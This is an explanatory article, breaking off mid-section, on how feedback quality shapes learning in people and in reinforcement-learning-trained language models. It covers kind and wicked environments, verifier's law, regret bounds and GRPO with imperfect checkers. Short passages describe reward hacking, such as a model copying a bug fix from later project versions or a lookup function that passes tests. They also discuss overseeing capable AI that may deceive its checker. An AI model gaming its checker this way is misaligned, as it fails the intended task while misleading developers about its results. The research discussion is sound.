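# How the visibility of errors shapes learning in people and AI systems

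## What makes an error visible or hidden

Feedback is information a learner receives about how good its action or answer was. People need it to acquire skills, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly by attempting tasks and receiving a score for each attempt. The quality of feedback varies greatly between tasks. Some mistakes become apparent within seconds, while others become apparent years later, go unnoticed, or look like successes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how these differences affect human judgement. Researchers who train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now face the same question about their models.

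Software testing makes errors relatively easy to see. A programmer writes a function and then runs tests, short pieces of code that call the function with known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct results. Within seconds, a failing test shows which input failed and how far off the output was. The programmer can then change a line and run the tests again, losing almost no time.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story that the medical author Lewis Thomas recorded. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast. The forecasts always came true because he was carrying the infection from patient to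 patient on his hands. Each new case strengthened his belief in the method, and more practice would have strengthened it further. To discover the mistake, he would have needed to diagnose some patients without touching them.

### How a language model learns from reward

A language model can learn from the kind of feedback a programmer gets. Given a request, the model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. In reinforcement learning, developers give the policy a task and let it make several attempts. A checker (also called a "verifier" or "grader"), which is a program or model, decides how much reward each attempt earns. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make responses like the successful ones more probable, and the cycle repeats. In the textbook *Reinforcement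 Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that a model may go over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, and that the improvement carries over to questions it has never seen.

The common algorithms update a model by comparing the scores of its attempts at the same task. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, the scores don't show which approach was better, and the model learns nothing from that task. In 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks, and several of them wanted at least one success in every 64 or 128 attempts.

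The simplest checker is an automatic one. Lambert gives the example of a model asked to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and marks its final answer, and a script gives a reward of 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs the code and checks that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Many different programs can be correct, and one set of tests can accept them all. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

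No script of this kind can score an explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, because the explanation's quality depends on its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Developers can instead have people compare responses, then use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model. It predicts which response people would prefer and scores the policy's attempts in their place. *RubricHub* (2026) places this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the main early methods for fitting language models to human preferences.

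A newer alternative is to have a language model, called a judge, read and grade the response. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. It scores the response on each criterion, and a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). A rubric for medical advice might give most of its points for the right diagnosis and a few for plain language. Judges extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key, but this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

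### Six properties of feedback

Whether a person or a model finds out about a mistake depends on how quickly feedback arrives, how complete, accurate and noisy it is, how well it identifies the step at fault, and how much effort or money it takes to obtain. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman discussed much of this in a 1986 report. They argued that experience doesn't necessarily correct bad decisions, because learning requires accurate and immediate feedback, and the feedback that managers, entrepreneurs and politicians get is often neither.

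Delay is the easiest of these to recognise. A cook can taste a sauce and add salt straight away, while a saver who picks the wrong pension fund may not find out until retirement. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's contrast between a weather forecaster, who soon learns how good the forecast was, and an emergency physician, who must decide quickly and sees only the short-term result. The delay also varies between AI tasks. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check it immediately, because its correctness depends only on the text and the rules of the language. A model's forecast of next year's election can't be checked until the election takes place.

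Feedback is complete when it covers every option, including those the learner rejected. Employers see how the people they hired perform but never see how the rejected applicants would have done. This is called selective feedback, and it often comes from choices that can't be reversed. The firm fills the post once, and, as Tversky and Kahneman observe of decisions in general, there is often no information about what another decision would have brought. Feedback for spam filters is also selective, because users complain about junk in their inbox but seldom check the spam folder for genuine messages. Training on a coding task largely avoids the problem, since developers can restore the original files and let the model try 64 different repairs of the same bug.

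Prompt feedback on every choice can still be wrong. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a person who smiles at an acquaintance, gets a smile back and concludes that the acquaintance likes them, although the acquaintance might not have smiled otherwise. Automatic checks can also be wrong. The three Fibonacci tests would pass a function that calculates nothing and looks up stored answers for 0, 1 and 10. Such a function is an accepted error, meaning a wrong response that the checker passes. A checker can also make a wrong rejection by failing a correct response, perhaps because the model wrote 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. When people dispute the goal itself, it is hard to define an accurate verdict. Two raters may score a summary of a political quarrel in opposite ways without either making a mistake, and a reward model that learns from their verdicts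 will lean towards whichever view had more raters.

Noise, unlike inaccuracy, has no direction. A poker player can play a hand well and still lose it. Tversky and Kahneman add that random variation does the most damage where unlikely outcomes are involved. A builder who skimps on flood protection, for example, can get good results for years before a flood. Judges are noisy checkers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites reliability studies in which a single judge's scores varied from run to run and also shifted with the position and length of the responses. Repeating the evaluation averages out the variation between runs, but it doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, because that bias is present in every run.

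Even when an error is visible, its cause may not be. Suppose a shop's sales fall after the owner has changed the prices and the opening hours, and a rival has opened across the street. The owner knows that something went wrong but has little idea what, because the outcome had several causes. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code, searching documents or clicking through websites, have the same problem whenever their only score comes at the end. Researchers distinguish outcome feedback, which covers only the final result, from step feedback, which covers each step towards it. The prime-number check gives outcome feedback, so a model that makes two addition errors that happen to cancel out still gets the full reward. If it makes a single error in the last line, it gets no reward for the sound work before it.

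People check for errors less often when checking takes more time or money. Checking every statement in a long essay can take longer than writing it did, so errors remain that a patient reader could have found. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers bear much of the expense before training starts. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard for a single training task were between $200 and $2,000, but once the task and its automatic checker exist, developers can run the check repeatedly at little expense. Checking advice on a rare disease stays expensive if a specialist has to read each new answer.

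The typhoid physician's feedback was easy to get and had almost no noise. Its only flaw was that it was inaccurate, because he had caused the outcome that he took for confirmation. Tversky and Kahneman name another obstacle, which is that most important decisions are unique, so even perfect feedback on one may be no help with the next.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in 2001. In his early usage, a learning environment is kind if it gives people timely and truthful feedback. It is wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading, which can leave people confident in quite inaccurate responses. The 2015 article by Hogarth and colleagues recast the idea as a comparison of two settings. A person gathers experience in the learning setting and uses it to predict or choose in the target setting. The environment is kind when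 the information in the two settings matches. In their running example, a personnel manager has seen how test scores related to job performance among past applicants and now uses the test to select new ones. The two settings can relate in six ways.

| Case | Relation between the settings | The personnel manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
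| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The firm hired nobody who scored below 10, so there are no data on low scorers |
| D (wicked) | The target setting covers only part of the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it |
| E (wicked) | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | Recruits who scored above 10 received excellent mentors, which raised their performance |
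| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

The physician belongs in Case E, which covers self-fulfilling prophecies, because his hands made his forecasts come true, just as the mentors make the predictions of the manager's test come true. Case C is probably the most common in ordinary working life. Investors overestimate the returns of mutual funds because fund companies drop the poor performers from their lists. Managers notice when an employee falls short of a target but rarely learn how much more the employee could have done. Learners can also create gaps in the evidence themselves. In what psychologists call the hot stove effect, a manager abandons a new process after a bad first result and so never collects the observations that might have changed the manager's mind.

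Prediction can still be difficult in a kind environment. With enough random error, the manager in Case B may predict worse than the manager in Case C. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the cause of the error, because a larger sample of the same sort might not help when the mismatch is systematic. They also admit that there is no clear rule for correcting an estimate when part of the evidence is missing, even for a person who knows it is missing. People commonly assume that the two settings match. A kind environment is necessary for good judgement but does not guarantee it, and if errors persist there, the fault lies with the person's reasoning.

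The 2015 definition is wider than the earlier one in a way that matters for AI. In Case D, the manager's feedback may all have been prompt and truthful, but the applicants changed. Similarly, a coding model may train on tasks with thorough tests and then work on projects that have few tests and whose owners care how easy the code will be to maintain. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Training on the tests alone gives the model no feedback on that difference.

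### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), built a general prediction on the ease of checking. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
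- A check takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- The checker can rank solutions by quality, where a bare pass or fail would not.

Wei reasons that models learn faster under these conditions because developers can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information. His conditions cover delay, cost, noise and accuracy but not attribution, and the fourth, "low noise", combines random and systematic errors. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* (November 2025) and adds completeness. He calls for an environment where a model can start again from the beginning, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He argues that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas older software automated what they could specify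 in rules.

People can make a task more verifiable. Wei points out that a competition math problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and that good test cases do the same for code. Kim notes a difference in *Rethinking Verifiability*: the solver can check a coding task that comes with its own tests, whereas only someone who holds the key can check a competition problem. After training, a model working on a new problem can still run tests, but it has no answer key to compare with.

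Wei's evidence is benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems used to measure progress in the field. Most are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark that failed his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore has the same gap as Case C. Tasks that are hard to check but that AI learned easily would count against the law, and few such tasks become benchmarks. The rapid advance of AI in mathematics and programming is better support. So is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem it has worked on is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The developers want only the answer to that problem, so the learning setting and the target setting are identical, and no transfer is needed.

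### Whether checking is easier than producing

According to Wei, checking an answer can be easier than producing it, about as hard, or harder. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but confirming that it is healthy would take years. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly is more doubtful. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but cannot easily tell whether the site leaks passwords.

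Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Much of the intuition that checking is easier comes from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Since NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, we can infer little from it about other problems. For example, writing a program that halts (eventually stops running) is trivial, since a single instruction will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

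One way to make errors easier to detect is to have the producer do some of the checker's work. The newsletter Computer Things notes that someone who claims "this program halts" can support the claim by stating the number of steps it takes. The checker then runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. A checker can also refuse doubtful cases. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and it comes out at almost exactly six inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it with precision instruments.

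That works as long as the producer is cooperative. A producer who gains from deceiving the checker will look for any submission that gets through, so the checker has to judge every one correctly. Peer review seems easier than research partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Secure software may be easier to write than to certify, because the author can keep to simple constructions while the inspector must assess whatever code is submitted.

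Defenders of checking answer that confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding it. An inspector may need weeks to discover a security hole, but once someone has pointed it out, a demonstration attack is enough to confirm it. The same seems to hold for contests in writing code that looks innocent but misbehaves, where outsiders can usually follow the trick once they hear it explained. People might therefore supervise capable AI systems by having other AI systems search for flaws and judging only the flaws these report. This is a good answer, but confirming and repairing a series of flaws never proves that none remain, and any list of examples would omit flaws too subtle for people to recognise. The objection is strongest for claims of absence, such as that a program has no security hole. Many websites deal with this by letting visitors use only a few simple formatting marks, because it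 is difficult to verify that a visitor's raw web code is harmless.

A policy in training can put its checker in the same difficult position without any intention to deceive. Each update makes rewarded responses more likely, including those rewarded because the checker made a mistake. An exploitable error is a mistake that the policy can learn to trigger on purpose. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while failing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One warned that a model asked to fix a bug may simply look through later versions of the project, which already contain the fix.

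## Theory: learning when only some errors are seen

Online learning, a branch of computer science, studies how much a learner loses when part of its feedback is missing. In the standard model, the learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose a commuter chooses between two roads on 200 mornings and arrives late 60 times. If taking the better road every day would have led to 45 late arrivals, the commuter's regret is 15. A learner is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Most theorems in the field concern minimax regret, the regret of the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence of losses.

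### What each action reveals

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) represents feedback as a graph. Each action is a point, and an arrow from one action to another means that choosing the first reveals the loss of the second. An action that reveals its own loss has an arrow to itself. An investor who puts everything into one stock each day can look up the other prices in the evening, so every action has an arrow to itself and to every other action. A website that shows each visitor one advertisement learns only whether the visitor clicked on that one, so each advertisement has an arrow only to itself. Researchers call this pattern bandit feedback.

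An action is strongly observable if it reveals its own loss or if all the other actions reveal it. It is weakly observable if neither condition holds but at least one other action reveals its loss. A problem is classified by its least observable action, as strongly observable, weakly observable or unobservable.

| Class | Minimax regret grows like | For T = 1,000,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
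| Strongly observable | √T | 1,000 | A website chooses which advertisement to show |
| Weakly observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | An agency chooses between two translation programs and can pay for a review |
| Unobservable | T | 1,000,000 | The same agency has no reviewer |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The agency's customers cannot read the original documents, so they never report a mistake. A bilingual reviewer can grade both programs on a document, but charges a fee.

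Without the reviewer, the agency learns nothing, even from a million documents. Alon and colleagues prove that in an unobservable problem, any learner's regret over T rounds can reach at least T/4. Suppose that nobody ever sees the loss of one action and that every other action loses 1/2 per round. The hidden loss is either always 0 or always 1. The learner sees the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it picks the hidden action at least half the time, it loses at least T/4 more than necessary when the hidden loss is 1. If it picks that action less often, it loses at least T/4 more than necessary when the hidden loss is 0.

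### Why the rates differ

Suppose that the click rates of two advertisements differ by a small gap, g. A website needs about 1/g² showings to tell them apart, and it loses g clicks on average each time it shows the worse one, so it loses about 1/g clicks in finding out. If it never finds out, it may lose gT clicks over T rounds. Regret is greatest when these two losses are equal, which happens when the gap is 1/√T, and it is then about √T. With a million visitors, the hardest case is a difference of one click in a thousand showings. Regret is smaller for wider gaps, which the website detects sooner, and for narrower ones, which do little harm even if it never detects them.

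The translation agency, by contrast, pays the reviewer in full however similar the two programs are. Let each review cost 1, and suppose that the agency orders m reviews and then stays with the program that did better. An average of m noisy observations is typically off by about 1/√m, so the agency loses about that much in each later round. Its regret is about

m + T/√m.

With a million documents, the regret is about 100,100 with 100 reviews, 20,000 with 10,000 reviews, and 103,000 with 100,000 reviews. For T documents, the regret is smallest when the number of reviews, m, is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is then of that order too. Alon and colleagues prove that no schedule can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

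Their algorithm, Exp3.G, reaches both rates by reserving a small share of rounds for exploration. For a million rounds, the share is about one in 1,000 in the simplest strongly observable problems, and about one in 100 when a single inspecting action reveals everything. The algorithm also divides each loss it observes by the probability of observing it. A loss that had a 1% chance of being observed is therefore multiplied by 100, which keeps the estimates right on average. Learners who do not explore on purpose have no such guarantee, including the manager in the hot stove effect, who has stopped exploring altogether.

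### Screening, inspection and random gaps

The choice between hiring and rejecting an applicant is strongly observable, even though an employer sees only how the people it hires perform. Hiring reveals its own loss and the loss of rejecting, because the recruit's performance shows whether a rejection would have been a mistake. Hiring is the only alternative to rejecting, so rejecting meets the condition that all the other actions reveal its loss. Alon and colleagues discuss the same structure under the name "apple tasting", in which a learner either ships an apple untasted or tastes it and throws it away.

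The employer gets the faster rate because hiring, the informative action, could also be the best action. If hiring and rejecting lead to similar losses, trial hires add little loss. If hiring is much worse, a few trials are enough to show it. But the theorem compares the employer only with someone who hires everybody or nobody, whereas a real employer wants a rule that depends on test scores. The theorem also assumes that the employer keeps hiring a few people it expects to do badly, which a firm may find hard to justify.

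The agency's problem is in the weak class because the agency has two programs to compare. It can't observe either program's loss by using the programs, so it can compare them only through the review, which is never the best way to handle a document. If the agency had a single program and a reviewer, its problem would again have the structure of apple tasting.

A learner can keep regret low without seeing its own losses. Alon and colleagues imagine a police officer who stands at one of K locations each day. Any criminal who sees the officer leaves unnoticed, and in the evening the officer reads a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. The officer never learns whether standing there prevented anything, but regret grows at the same rate as with full feedback. However, removing two arrows from a full-feedback problem can raise the rate to T^(2/3), if one action no longer reveals its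 own loss and one other action no longer reveals it either. The learner may then have to choose between those two actions when every action that would help it compare them has a high loss.

Regret also depends on the number of actions. With 100 stocks and a million rounds, the investor's regret is about 2,100, while a website with 100 advertisements has a regret of about 10,000, although both problems are strongly observable. A weakly observable problem of the same size with one inspecting action also has a regret of about 10,000. The theorem requires T to be at least K³ because, in shorter games, having many actions can add more regret than poor observability does. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) narrowed down how regret falls from the website's level to the investor's as actions reveal more about one another.

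Some feedback goes missing at random. In *Learning on the Edge*, Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022) study learners who observe each loss only with a certain probability. If each observation has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving, regret rises about tenfold in a strongly observable problem and about 4.6-fold in a weakly observable one, but in each case it still grows with the same power of T. Random gaps therefore harm learning less than systematic ones. The result assumes that the chance of an observation does not depend on the size of the loss, so it does not cover a firm that hears only from its angriest customers.

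### Partial monitoring

The learner may also see a signal that differs from its loss. For example, a shop that sets a price sees whether the customer bought, but not how much the customer would have paid. Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems. It describes each problem with two tables, which give the loss and the signal for every combination of the learner's action and the state of the world.

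Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the finite version in 2001. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), they proved that a game is either hopeless or allows regret of order T^(3/4), and later authors lowered the exponent to 2/3. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed that games with two possible states, apart from some degenerate ones, have only four possible regret rates. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games.

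The four classes are called trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. In a trivial game, one action is always best, so there is nothing to learn and the regret is zero. Easy games have regret of order √T, hard games T^(2/3) and hopeless games T. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference by how much loss the learner must accept to get information, which is little in an easy game and a lot in a hard one. In a hopeless game, no action supplies the information, for instance because two rival actions always produce the same signal. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) uses observability to separate easy games from hard ones. Roughly, a game is locally observable, and therefore easy, if the learner can compare two rival actions using only actions that are close to the best. It is hard if the comparison requires signals from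 clearly inferior actions.

Alon and colleagues show that any feedback graph with losses of 0 or 1 can be rewritten as a partial monitoring game. The rates match, with easy games corresponding to strong observability, hard games to weak observability and hopeless games to no observability. In both theories, the rate depends mostly on whether the learner can gather information while taking actions that might be the best ones.

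### Delay

A learner may get complete feedback on every action but get it late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how outcomes are generated. In a stochastic problem, all outcomes come from one fixed probability distribution, so old feedback is as informative as new feedback, and the learner loses only through the choices it makes while waiting. Delay increases regret by an amount roughly proportional to the largest number of actions awaiting feedback at once.

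In an adversarial problem, where outcomes can follow any pattern, delay multiplies the regret. If every verdict arrives 99 rounds late, Joulani and colleagues run 100 copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the verdict on its last action before it acts again. Over a million rounds, each copy plays 10,000 rounds. If each copy's regret is the square root of the number of rounds it plays, each has a regret of 100 and together they have a regret of 10,000, compared with 1,000 without delay. More generally, a delay of d rounds turns a regret bound of f(T) into (d + 1) × f(T/(d + 1)). In a stochastic problem, the same 99-round delay would add only about 100 to the regret, up to a constant.

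An opponent can force this cost on a learner who sees all the losses by changing them only once every 100 rounds, so that the learner learns the losses for each block only after it ends. Joulani and colleagues left open whether their bound is the best possible for learners who don't see all the losses.

These formulas measure delay in decisions, while people usually measure it in days. An online shop that sells 1,000 items a day and waits a week for returns is waiting on about 7,000 outcomes at any time, but new ones keep arriving. A saver who picks a pension fund once is waiting on only one outcome, but it arrives after their last decision, so even a mathematically optimal way of handling delay can't help them.

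### Finding the step at fault

A task with ten steps and two options at each step has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If only one is correct and the learner gets a mark only at the end, blind guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 choices. Remembering failed sequences and not repeating them roughly halves that. If the learner gets a mark after each step, it needs at most two choices per step, or 20 in all. Each extra step doubles the average number of attempts when the mark comes only at the end, but adds at most two choices when every step is marked.

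*The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats outcome feedback and step feedback as the ends of a scale, with a mark after every k steps in between. If the ten-step learner gets a mark after step five and another after step ten, it needs about 32 attempts on average for each half, or 320 choices in total, which is about 97% fewer than with a single mark at the end.

The combination lock, a standard construction in reinforcement learning theory, is a formal version of a similar problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a variant of it to prove that the number of samples needed for some tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when a good exploration strategy exists.

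The exponential number of attempts comes from guessing blindly. A learner that already picks the right option 90% of the time gets all ten steps right in about 35% of attempts, so it needs about three attempts on average. More generally, according to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), outcome feedback does not inherently require much more data than step feedback, provided that the data cover good behaviour well enough. Long tasks can still be too hard for a fairly skilled learner. At 90% per step, it completes a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while at 99% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time.

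Learners can also partly work out for themselves which step caused an error when feedback doesn't show it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for judging final results also became better at finding the first wrong step, though they improved less in agent tasks than in mathematics.

### How much a pass or fail mark can teach

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a learner can get from a single mark. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, the mark carries on average at most

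H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This limit is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, about 0.12 bits when one in 64 passes, and about 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 passes, so at that last rate it takes about 88 attempts to get a single bit. The limit falls again as p approaches 1, because a mark that is almost certain to be a pass also carries little information. At the minimum success rates that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, the marks still carry some information.

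A correct answer can carry much more information than a pass-or-fail mark. If a model gave the right word a probability of one in 1,000, seeing that word provides about 10 bits. The essay *bits per sample* makes this comparison and adds that a model spends much of its training at low pass rates, if each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same computation. It also argues that reinforcement learning provides more information per sample once the pass rate is above one half. That claim is doubtful, because a learner who sees the right answer can work out whether its own attempt would have passed, so the answer cannot carry less information than the mark.

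The gap looks even larger per token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads and writes. Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict each next token in a vast body of text. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a token provides at most about 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail mark at the end of a 10,000-token solution provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a mark at the end of a million-token task provides at most a hundredth of that. A model may learn less than these maximums, and some bits are worth more than others. Developers can also raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit.

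Experiments with very small updates fit the idea that reinforcement learning conveys little information. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the model's 8 billion weights and trained a small add-on instead. Even with only 3 million adjustable numbers, the add-on did as well as training all the weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with 7.6 billion. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

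Morris and colleagues also trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions. On a set of school-level word problems, this raised the model's score from 76% to 83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91%. They argue that a worked solution contains far more bits than a reward, but the model has no indication of which ones matter, so it has to learn the wording along with the method. The few bits in a reward all concern success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, makes the same argument but adds that a few relevant bits are enough only if pretraining has already brought the model close to the skill. Game-playing programs that learned from scratch by reinforcement learning had to learn everything from rewards, and they needed enormous amounts of play.

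The 13-number result supports this condition, since an update that small could hardly contain a new mathematical method. Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Bit counts also predict learning speed poorly. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher model graded every token, which can supply thousands of times more information per attempt than a single mark, but the student needed only 7 to 10 times fewer updates.

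### From the theorems to pretrained models

The regret theorems assume a short, fixed list of actions, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. The requirement that T be at least K³ would then mean 10¹⁵⁰ rounds. The theorems also treat actions as unrelated unless an arrow connects them, whereas updating a language model on one response changes the probabilities of many others. Finally, the learners in these theorems start with no knowledge and face an opponent who picks the worst possible losses. A language model starts with some knowledge, and its developers, rather than an opponent, choose the tasks and can adjust their difficulty.

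Regret also counts every mistake made during learning. That suits medicine, where a physician's early patients are harmed by those mistakes. In AI training, a failed attempt usually wastes only computing time, and developers care about the final model. The classification still identifies problems that no amount of practice will solve, because a learner that relies only on feedback cannot distinguish between two possible worlds that produce the same feedback. But its exponents do not predict how fast a language model will improve. All these results also assume that any feedback the learner receives is correct, so checkers that give wrong verdicts need a separate theory.

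Theorists have begun to model the learner as pretrained rather than blank. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies how training depends on the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. It proves, for a simple class of models, that unless the learner collects a very large amount of feedback, the computation it needs can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the base model's probability of producing a good response, up to a limit. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a guarantee that improves as the base model becomes more likely to produce highly rewarded solutions.

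Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could already do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which the trained model did better on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both had many attempts. In another count it cites, with up to 1,024 attempts, only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks could be solved by the trained model but not by the base model. Developers can raise a low starting pass rate by beginning with easier tasks and increasing the difficulty as the model improves. *bits per sample* gives the example of AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half, where each result provides the most information, and AlphaGo found moves that human players had not taught it.

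A model can also get stuck when its pass rate is well above zero. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses problems that a model solves by chaining simpler operations. If the base model picks the correct operation often enough, training makes it pick that operation more often. Otherwise, a wrong operation that sometimes leads to the right answer can earn more reward on average than the correct one, and training then makes the wrong operation more common, even though every answer is marked accurately.

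## Theory: training a model against an imperfect checker

Many developers train models on a checker's verdicts with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the trained model's other attempts at the same task.

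### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

GRPO treats the attempts at one task as a group and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. With outcome feedback, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the correct steps of a failed solution become less probable along with the faulty one.

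Suppose two of eight responses pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each fail has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58.

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
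| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column also shows how strongly each group affects the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the update from a group is a direction, from the failed responses towards the passing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. The multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split between passes and failures.

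Under this formula, the model also learns nothing from an all-fail group, because each reward equals the average and so every advantage is zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this holds even when every response is unsafe. The only remaining influence is the KL penalty, which some developers add to discourage the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started from.

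Groups in which every attempt gets the same verdict are common. If each attempt passes with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, that is about 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for a model. They found that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal.

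Developers can discard these groups and sample new ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead gives every pass an advantage of +1 and every fail −1, regardless of how the other responses in the group scored. When all eight responses fail, the update then pushes the policy away from all of them, although it doesn't show what would have worked.

### When a passing response is wrong

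Suppose one of the two passing responses is an accepted error. The calculation uses only the rewards, so the error gets the same +1.73 as the correct response, and the update reinforces both equally.

The effect is worse on a task that the model cannot yet solve. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker passes one of them, the accepted error gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table, when the group should have had no effect. The opposite mistake does less harm here. If the checker rejects the only correct response, all eight fail and the group has no effect, so the model doesn't learn from the correct response, but no error is reinforced either.

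A checker's mistakes can also penalise correct answers directly. Developers without an answer key sometimes treat the model's most common answer as the correct one. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example with 32 responses: 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 pass, so each has an advantage of about +0.88, while each correct response has an advantage of about −1.13. The update is likely to make the shared wrong answer even more common.

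### Random mistakes and the factor J

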